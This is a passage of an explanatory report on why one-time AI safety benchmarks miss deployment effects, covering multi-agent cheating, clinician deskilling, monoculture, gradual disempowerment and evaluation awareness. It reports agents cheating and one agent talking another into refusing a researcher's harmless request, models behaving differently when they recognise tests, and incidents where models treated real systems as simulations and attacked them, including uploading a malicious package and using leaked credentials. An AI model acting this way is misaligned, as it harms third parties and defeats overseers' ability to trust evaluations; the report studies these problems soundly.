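In the same deployment, one agent made another more cautious. A researcher had separately asked two agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. When they later exchanged summaries of their work, the agent that had refused warned that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and the other agreed to stop complying with such requests.

Vaid measured the effect of warnings more systematically. When a record without labels contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

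A separate checking agent can also help. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, every checker reduced the number of cheats in the final output when the team received the checker's rejections as feedback. But even the checkers that let through almost no cheats rejected some genuine solutions.

Interaction can also improve accuracy on some tasks. Kim and colleagues found that teams with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

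### What multi-agent benchmarks can settle

Some benchmarks already test several agents together, including nine of the 40 in the catalogue described earlier. These benchmarks are still rare in the reports developers publish with new models. In August 2026, Anderson could point to only two examples: some basic tests in the report on Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

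A multi-agent benchmark can reveal failures that don't occur when agents are tested alone, but its designers' choice of agents, links between them, task and run length can determine the result. In Vaid's experiments, the cheating rate of gpt-5.6-luna ranged from about 1% in teams of 256 with an empty record to 100% when the record contained three accepted cheats. Each rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured.

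Testing every combination of models is impractical. Ten models can form 715 different groups of four, and varying which agents can see one another's work adds more cases. Results from small groups may also not hold for large ones. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that as groups grew, the majority's influence tended to stay level or strengthen, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. Larger groups were therefore likely to be at least as susceptible to collective misalignment as the groups of 50 in its main study.

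Testers can reduce the problem by measuring how each model responds to other agents, instead of reporting one score for one group. They could show a model no cheats, one cheat or several, change the label from accepted to rejected, and add a warning. Simulations could then use these responses to estimate what happens in many networks. Testers would still need to check the results against real groups, because agents can respond to one another in ways the testers did not anticipate.

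Results from one set of teams can also carry over to others for some purposes. A statistical model by Kim and colleagues correctly identified the best team structure for 87% of the configurations it had not seen, but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. Multi-agent benchmarks may likewise be better for comparing designs than for predicting how often a particular deployment will fail. Such comparisons would still help a developer decide, for example, whether an automatic check should label work as accepted before anyone has reviewed it.

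Agents' behavior is harder to predict when they come from different companies, because no single developer controls which agents interact. A new release from one company can change the situations that another company's agents encounter, even if the second company changes nothing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that such interactions will increase soon, with considerable uncertainty about what they will look like at scale.

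## Slow social change that no single model test records

A group of AI agents can interact many times in an afternoon, but people's skills, the variety of what they produce and the institutions they depend on change over months or years. These can get worse while every new model passes its tests.

Suppose a hospital's AI system misreads 2% of scans, and the doctors who check its work catch 80% of those errors, leaving mistakes in 0.4% of scans. The hospital later replaces it with a system that misreads only 1%, but by then the doctors have had less practice and catch only half of the errors, so mistakes remain in 0.5% of scans. A benchmark would correctly show that the new system makes half as many errors, but not that patients are slightly worse off.

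### Skills after routine AI use

The best-known evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it for some examinations but not others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews their results. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

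The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so other changes over those months could explain the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and a different mix of patients. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would tend to raise detection because men were more likely to have adenomas. But Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

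In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably spots growths. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They also pointed out that skill loss could distort trials of AI. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrived, and now find them in 30% with it and 22% without it. A trial comparing the two now would measure a gain of 8 percentage points from AI, although detection has risen by only 2 points since before AI arrived.

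A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
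| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7%, with a range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The corresponding estimate in the Polish study was a 31% fall, although that study counted adenomas.

Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to rely on a tool that did not help them. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

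Randomised experiments provide clearer evidence of short-term effects, though on simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then removed the AI without warning. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the practice phase, which weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. A second experiment used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. Participants who said they had mostly asked for direct answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. Since people chose how to use the AI, that comparison does not establish that asking for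 answers caused the lower scores.

People's performance with AI can also be a poor guide to their performance without it. In a logic-puzzle experiment, Wu, Belem and Fu (*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 2026) found that predictions based on people's scores with AI overestimated how well they would do after the AI was removed.

People can also fail to acquire a skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those prompted to use an AI assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The article also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on automated software that did not use AI. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

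The effect depends on how the assistant helps. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help made students perform worse when they later worked without it, but a tutor designed to guide students largely avoided the harm. It also cites an experiment that detected no later loss of skill. A benchmark that scores only whether an answer is correct and complete could favour the unrestricted assistant over the tutor.

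### Writing, ideas and code that become more alike

AI can improve each person's work while making a group's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a language model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. A test that rated one story at a time would record only the improvement. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which ChatGPT users each came up with more ideas, but the ideas overlapped more across the group because the model suggested similar ones to different people.

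Similar wording does not necessarily mean similar ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) separated the two by studying 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle. Many programs set a "random seed", an arbitrary number that makes their random choices repeatable. The share of those programs that used 42, a joke from a comic novel, rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to 91.9% by May 2026.

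Variable names and routine steps such as loading data also became more alike, but Burtch found no significant narrowing in how people approached the problems, probably because contestants chose the approach themselves and left the routine details to the AI. They also had a strong incentive to differ from their rivals, so the result may not hold where people let the AI choose the approach too.

Such trends are hard to measure. Researchers often convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how similar the lists are on average. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show that with some embeddings this average mostly tracks text length. They re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservative discussion on Reddit had become more uniform relative to liberal discussion after late 2022. When they replaced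 every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference remained. The difference disappeared once they controlled for length. The corrected measure showed the two camps becoming more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

This problem mainly affects studies that follow text over time or compare texts of different lengths. Liu and Shu treat the effect in Doshi and Hauser's experiment as real but warn that a common correction can reverse it. The evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike is therefore stronger in controlled experiments than in studies of whole websites.

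### Many institutions, one model

Burtch points out that a suggestion can be harmless to each person who accepts it and still create a risk when everyone accepts it. The same applies to institutions that share a model. Suppose ten institutions each use a system that fails in 1% of cases. The systems may fail independently, or all ten institutions may use the same system, which fails on the same cases everywhere:

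| | Independent failures | Same system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per case | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one institution fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

Ten institutions can each use a system that scores 99% on a benchmark, whether they share one system or use different ones. If a million people each deal with all ten, about 10,000 of them will meet a failure everywhere under a shared system, but almost certainly none will if the systems fail independently. Sharing is worse when a person needs only one institution to get the case right, such as one bank willing to lend. It is better when a single failure anywhere would be a disaster, because sharing lowers the chance that at least one institution fails.

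Buying models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies.

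When one model grades another, it tends to accept mistakes it would make itself, which weakens the test. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

They also simulated 20 firms that use language models to rank real résumés for the same job and interview the top quarter. If every firm used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were random. When each firm picked a model at random from those available, about 20% got no interview. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case the agreement between models was correct.

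Random choice is also a questionable baseline for errors, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we compare.

Concern about shared algorithms predates today's chatbots. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces its formal version to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off. Raghavan has since argued that some versions of the concern are mistaken. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Once the first firm hires the top candidate,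 the applicant it ranked second may become the next firm's first choice.

Their reply is weaker when the number of places is not fixed. A bank that lends to everyone above a cut-off has no set number of loans to give, so a shared error can increase the number of people whom every bank refuses. Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people get through when separate algorithms apply fixed cut-offs, but they consider such cut-offs unrealistic for hiring. They are more convinced by the objection that several algorithms together contain more information than one of equal quality and are more likely to give unfamiliar kinds of candidate a chance. Combining the algorithms into a single larger one could recover that advantage, if firms can do this in practice.

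### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system tries to seize power. This is a much larger claim than those about lost skills and shared errors, which researchers can measure directly, and it rests mainly on reasoning and historical comparison.

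Their argument starts with two reasons institutions serve people. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

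In an invented example, a government spends 10 units on schools, and the better-educated workers later pay 12 units more in tax. The government gains 2 units, so it has a financial reason to fund the schools even if it does not care about its citizens. If AI takes over so much work that the extra tax falls to 6 units, the government loses 4 units. Voters can still demand the schools, but the government no longer has a financial reason to fund them.

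Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but it cannot show how strong the effect of AI would be. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but the state still needs police officers and civil servants, who can refuse orders, whereas AI might replace these workers too.

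They make a similar argument about culture. Harmful ideologies have so far needed human followers, so those that badly damaged their followers tended to die out. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, that limit would weaken.

In the milder outcome, people grow richer but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Each AI system could follow its instructions throughout, so it would pass a test of whether it obeys its developer and refuses harmful requests.

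### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another gradual route to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. In this "accumulative" account, smaller harms such as misinformation, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken society until an otherwise survivable shock causes a collapse. The usual "decisive" account involves a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

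A simple invented model captures the idea:

Resilience next year = resilience now − damage + repair

Suppose a society starts with a resilience of 100, loses 5 points a year to AI-related disruptions and repairs 3. After 20 years its resilience is 60. It could have survived a shock of 70 at the start, but the same shock would now cause a collapse. An assessor who looked at each year separately might reasonably call a loss of 5 points minor. If the society repaired 5 points a year, its resilience would stay at 100.

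The outcome depends on the rate of repair and the size of the shock, and Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds to other research. Without them, we can use the account to explain how small harms could add up to a catastrophe, but not to estimate how close a society is to one.

The two accounts also predict different warning signs. Kasirzadeh's path ends in a collapse that everyone would notice. In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy may grow quickly and public services may improve while people lose control of both.

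### Would institutions notice and correct the drift?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to stop such a drift even if they notice it, because companies and countries that limit their use of AI could lose out to those that don't. Companies that profit from AI can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

Another objection is that a healthy institution could correct a failing one. For example, a government could tax AI companies and share the money with people who had lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make citizens dependent on the government just as the government stopped depending on them. The economic solution would then rely on the government staying responsive to its citizens, which is also in doubt.

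Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that both accounts include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that holds them back, and that they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they believe a technology will do, so fear of AI could lead to protests, new laws or refusals to use it long before the predicted outcome arrives. In the resilience model, repair would then rise as damage becomes visible.

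This criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss attempts at correction and explain how they could backfire. But their examples show only that correction can fail, and give little evidence of how often it would. Jedlička's examples from the history of technology likewise show that people can change technology's course, but not that they will do so in time. Jedlička also doesn't expect resistance to make the transition smooth, because the conflict over AI could itself cause sudden upheaval.

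Zhou's own hospital is a small example of successful correction. It tried an AI colonoscopy tool for three months, found no improvement in detection and did not continue with it. The decision was relatively easy because the endoscopy unit already tracked its doctors' detection rates. People's influence over an economy or a government is much harder to measure, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that it often has no outside reference point.

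"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes tracking AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the share of popular content that people create. These figures would show whether institutions are coming to need people less. Testing the paper's central claim would also require evidence that institutions treat people worse as they need them less. Such evidence could come, for example, from comparing similar public agencies that automate at different speeds.

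## Where the comparison between fairness and AI safety holds and fails

The comparison between fairness metrics and safety benchmarks rests on a short argument:

1. A system can satisfy a fairness metric today and still do harm later, if its decisions change the population.
2. AI safety benchmarks also measure a system at one moment.
3. Deployed AI systems change their users, other AI systems and institutions.
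4. Therefore, benchmark results can mislead people about the later effects of AI systems.

### How far the argument goes

Theorems and simulations strongly support the claim about fairness metrics, but they show what can happen, not how often. The claim about benchmarks is true of most of them, since 170 of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed test predefined risks with prompts chosen in advance. The claim about deployment is best supported for AI agents, since planting examples of cheating in a shared record caused other agents to cheat. For users, researchers have shown that approval can change models and that models can change people, but they have not studied the two effects together as a loop. For institutions, the claim still rests largely on reasoning.

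One-time safety benchmarks can mislead because deployment may change the risk they measured. This conclusion is weak, and it doesn't depend on fairness research. The lending models add worked examples in which the change is large enough to reverse a decision. They cannot show how large the change would be for a chat model, because their results depend on default rates, credit scores and bank profits.

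To conclude that benchmarks approve the wrong systems, we need another premise, which is that the change is large enough to move a system across the pass mark. There is a simple limit on its size. Suppose each case has a loss between 0 and 1, and deployment replaces a share q of the cases with different ones. Then:

|Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D₀)| ≤ q

When feedback changes some share of cases, the failure rate can move by at most that share, because each changed case can at most go from no failure to certain failure, or the reverse. If 20% of a bank's borrowers default and lending changes 5% of the cases, the new default rate must lie between 15% and 25%. If a chat model fails on 1% of prompts and deployment changes 5% of its conversations, the new failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 6%. The same amount of feedback can raise the bank's defaults by at most a quarter but multiply the chat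 model's failures by six, so feedback can matter more, in relative terms, when failures are rare.

The error can also go in either direction. Suppose a developer releases only models that fail on less than 1% of prompts. Model A fails on 0.8%, but it attracts riskier requests after release and its failure rate rises to 1.5%. Model B fails on 1.2%, but its users learn to avoid the requests it handles badly and its rate falls to 0.7%. The benchmark passes A and rejects B, although B would have been safer in use. A stricter pass mark of 0.5% would reject both models.

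### Outcomes, corrections and responses

In lending, researchers can measure later outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid within a set period and how the borrower's credit score changed. Catastrophic AI risk has no agreed equivalent. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. Safety engineers in other fields set target probabilities for dangerous failures, but Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in words. Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. If no catastrophe happens, we will still not know which rating was right.

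This difference is smaller for other decisions and harms. Liu and colleagues also apply their model to college admissions, where they doubt that a single score can capture enough about a student. Some effects of AI, such as changes in doctors' detection rates, are as measurable as loan repayments.

Lending decisions repeat, so a bank can correct its mistakes. If a rule lowers a group's average score by 3.75 points, the bank can drop the rule the next year, and a borrower who lost 150 points by defaulting can regain them with two repayments, each of which adds 75 points. AI developers can correct some mistakes too, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, cannot recall every copy, and nobody can correct a mistake that causes human extinction.

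Some harms are only partly reversible. In one of four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, during a security exercise. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

Irreversible harms make feedback more important but harder to study. A bank may have to try a new lending policy to learn how it changes borrowers. Such a trial is reasonable when a mistake lowers a credit score by a few points, but not when it could cause a catastrophe.

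Lending models also specify how people respond to decisions. For example, a credit score rises by 75 points after a repayment, or an accepted applicant has a 70% chance of being qualified next time. Many of these numbers are assumptions, but a critic can change them and see how the result changes. There is no comparable model of how millions of people's requests would change after a year of using a chatbot. Anthropic says it does not know even how often the conditions that led to misbehaviour in its own tests arise in real use.

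Agents in simple settings are an exception. The simulations of the two-word naming game predicted a group's behaviour from its members' responses, as the lending models did, but used measured responses instead of assumed ones.

### What a clean result shows about rare failures

Suppose a model goes through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence, we set this chance equal to 5%:

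p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than about once in 1,000 trials. As a shortcut, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials:

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
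| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But a reader who sees only "0% failures" cannot tell whether the result came from 300 trials or 3 million, and Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report results without confidence intervals.

The calculation also assumes the trials are independent. If a tester runs 300 prompts ten times each and the model always handles the same prompt in the same way, the test contains only 300 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

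Most importantly, the limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If a failure happens only under particular conditions, then:

Failure rate = share of cases with those conditions × failure rate under those conditions

Suppose the conditions arise once in a million conversations and the model then fails 80% of the time. A random sample of 3,000 conversations has only a 0.3% chance of including any such conversation. If people start using the model in new ways and the conditions become 100 times as common, failures become 100 times as common too, although neither the model nor its test score has changed.

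Anthropic's incidents show how different the two rates can be. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many kinds of evaluation, and found nothing as severe beyond the four incidents. But when it recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs.

These figures measure different things. Most of the transcripts gave a model no opportunity to attack a real system, and they came from many models. In the simulation, an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the rate. Still, a random sample of those transcripts would almost certainly have contained no incident.

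### Models that recognise tests

A bank's scoring formula gives an application the same score whether a customer or an auditor submits it, but a language model may detect signs that it is being tested and respond differently. A one-time test of the model can then mislead from the first day, even without feedback.

Suppose a model treats 80% of test prompts as tests, but only 10% of real conversations. It gives a harmful reply 1% of the time when it treats a conversation as a test and 5% of the time otherwise:

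Measured failure rate = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

Failure rate in use = 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%

If the model instead behaves worse when it treats a conversation as a test, so that the 1% and 5% are swapped, the rate is 4.2% in the test and 1.4% in use. To correct a score, a tester would need to know how often a model recognises tests and how its behaviour changes when it does.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones.

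Part of this ability may come from superficial clues. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models, of which 24 did better than chance. The best scored 71% on the same kind of measure, compared with 82% for people. On prompts whose format didn't reveal their purpose, the best score fell to 62%, and some models that had done well dropped to about chance because they had mostly learned what a benchmark question looks like.

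Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests and had another model judge the replies. On average, the models complied with 18% of the plain requests. This fell to 13% when the prompt said a grader would assess the reply, but also to 12% when the prompt said the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

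These experiments changed the wording of the prompt, which may affect a model for other reasons. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, altered the models instead. They found the internal activity that accompanied reasoning about being tested, then edited the models' parameters to strengthen or weaken it. The table shows how often each model carried out harmful tasks involving real institutions, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University:

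| Model | Test awareness weakened | Unmodified | Test awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 29% | 36% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42% | 20% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9% | 12% | 28% |

If Qwen3 recognised a test, its results would look too favourable, since weakening its test awareness doubled its compliance. The other two models' results would look too unfavourable. However, the edits used to weaken test awareness may have had side effects, and these are small models from 2025.

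Later results are also mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about tests changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had little effect on open models' answers. It also cites evidence that models may behave more safely after learning about evaluations in training, even without mentioning being tested. Published tests could therefore create feedback by influencing later models and making their scores less informative.

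Testers cannot rely on models to mention that they recognise a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six open models. Yet at least 94% of each model's outputs on an honesty test gave no sign that the model recognised the test. The internal signal also barely predicted which outputs would mention this recognition.

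The outputs of newer commercial models mention tests more often. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because its outputs so often stated that it was being tested.

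### Real systems treated as simulations

In Anthropic's four incidents, models broke into other people's real systems during a test, whereas the usual worry is that a model behaves well in tests and badly in real use. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

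Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. In Anthropic's simulated recreation of the exercise, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs. They did so only after writing that the environment was fake. If these models would not have taken these actions on real systems, the test overstates their risk.

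Other evidence suggests that a model can use "it's only a simulation" as an excuse. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as readily, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier events were much more likely to judge the systems real. If a model uses this excuse whenever a task is difficult, its behaviour in simulations may be a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

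Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified a website as belonging to a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the site about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed that rate, but a clear instruction that access was prohibited reduced it to zero. A test that varied only how realistic the situation looked would not have revealed the instruction's effect.

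Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misconduct this severe. The company had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It has since added such tests, but considers building a test that represents behaviour in deployment an open research problem.

The incidents are better evidence of gaps in test coverage than of feedback, because earlier use of the models did not cause the configuration error. The only possible trace of feedback is that, when four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, one found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other copies had left behind.

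### The case for snapshot tests

Unlike long-term studies, snapshot tests are cheap enough to run on every version of a model, and other people can repeat them. They give every model the same prompts, so a difference between two models cannot come from different users or from events during the study. In a four-week trial with thousands of participants, researchers can compare only a few versions, and the developer may have replaced all of them by the time the results appear.

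Safety tests can also show a sign of a problem that developers fail to act on. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for stopping when it met a legitimate obstacle, and another version without them. The second version scored slightly worse on Anthropic's safety tests, but the difference was within the range the company had seen between earlier runs. Employees found the second version more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour.

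Irreversible harms strengthen the case for testing before release, because testing may prevent harms that a study of deployed systems can only record after they have happened.

Tests of dangerous abilities have a further advantage, because they can limit what feedback could produce. Risk is an average over cases, and an average cannot exceed its highest value. For any distribution D:

Risk(θ, D) ≤ the highest value of ℓ(θ; z) over all possible cases z

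If no request can get a model to design a working weapon, changing the mix of requests will not do so either. The tester therefore does not need to predict how users or other agents will respond.

The lending model contains a similar guarantee. A bank that lends only to people whose expected scores would rise cannot lower any group's expected average score, whatever mix of applicants its earlier loans have produced. This assumes that the bank judges repayment chances correctly and that rejections do no harm.

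To get this guarantee, a tester has to look for the worst case. Thousands of ordinary prompts without a failure are not enough, because an unusual prompt might still cause one. The tester must also consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

The guarantee also covers only harms that require the missing ability. Doctors can lose skills, and many institutions can make the same mistake, even if the AI system involved could never design a weapon. For some dangers, the most capable models do have the ability. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it has released. Safety then depends on how the models behave and on the safeguards around them, and test recognition and feedback can affect both.

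### How abilities change after a test

A test of ability applies to the system tested. After release, people can give the model new tools, train it further or combine it with other models. These changes produce a different system, which may exceed the limit that the test found.

More attempts alone can make a difference. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of tries. A tester who makes 50 attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes. A user who can make 300 attempts and recognise a correct result has a 95% chance of getting at least one. A tool that checks results automatically would therefore let users succeed reliably without any change to the model.

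Further training can change how a model tends to act. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. The simulated attack was designed to be simple, so the difference reflects the model's tendency to attack more than its skill. A developer who had tested only the original Opus 4.8 would have seen a rate of zero.

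Cooperation can fill gaps in ability. Suppose a dangerous project has ten steps. One model can do steps 1 to 6 and another can do steps 5 to 10. Each always fails the project alone, so both pass a safety test that counts completed projects. If the first model hands its work to the second after step 6, they can finish the project together. A person who can do the missing steps could help either model in the same way.

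An ability test therefore provides more reassurance the further the model falls short. A model that can do nine of the ten steps needs only one useful tool or one knowledgeable user to finish the task, while a model that can do only one would need a great deal of help, and its test result may stay valid for a long time.

Feedback from deployment can cause such changes. If users of a coding assistant keep asking it to look things up, the developer may give it internet access and then train the next version on how people use it. In the lending models, a bank's decisions change its applicants, and the bank may then adjust its cut-off, but it keeps making the same kind of decision. An AI developer that responds to its users can end up with a system that does things the original test never covered.

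## Methods for testing systems over time

To measure a delayed effect, a tester needs either records of what happened to people after earlier decisions or a model that predicts what will happen. Fairness researchers have built ELF, a training algorithm that relies on such records, and FairSense, a simulator that relies on such a model. AI developers, researchers and regulators use less formal methods, such as gradual releases and incident reports.

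### ELF and data on later outcomes

ELF, short for Enforcing Long-term Fairness, trains a decision model but returns it only if past data support a guarantee about its later effects. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, designed it for cases where nobody knows the formula linking decisions to later outcomes, which a bank would need in order to optimise those outcomes directly. For each past applicant, the bank has to supply:

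- the applicant's details and group
- whether the applicant repaid
- the old model's decision, and how likely the old model was to make it
- a later outcome, such as the applicant's savings rate two years afterwards

The bank also sets a minimum average outcome for the protected group, and the largest chance it will accept of receiving a model that falls short. ELF trains a candidate model on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. Since the recorded outcomes followed the old model's decisions, ELF gives each record a weight:

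Weight = new model's chance of making the recorded decision / old model's chance of making it

Suppose every applicant in a group had a 20% chance of approval under the old model and would have a 60% chance under the candidate. Approved applicants later saved 10% of their income on average and refused applicants saved 5%, so the group's average was 6%. ELF weights each approved applicant by 3 (0.6 / 0.2) and each refused applicant by 0.5 (0.4 / 0.8). For a group of 100, the estimated average under the candidate is:

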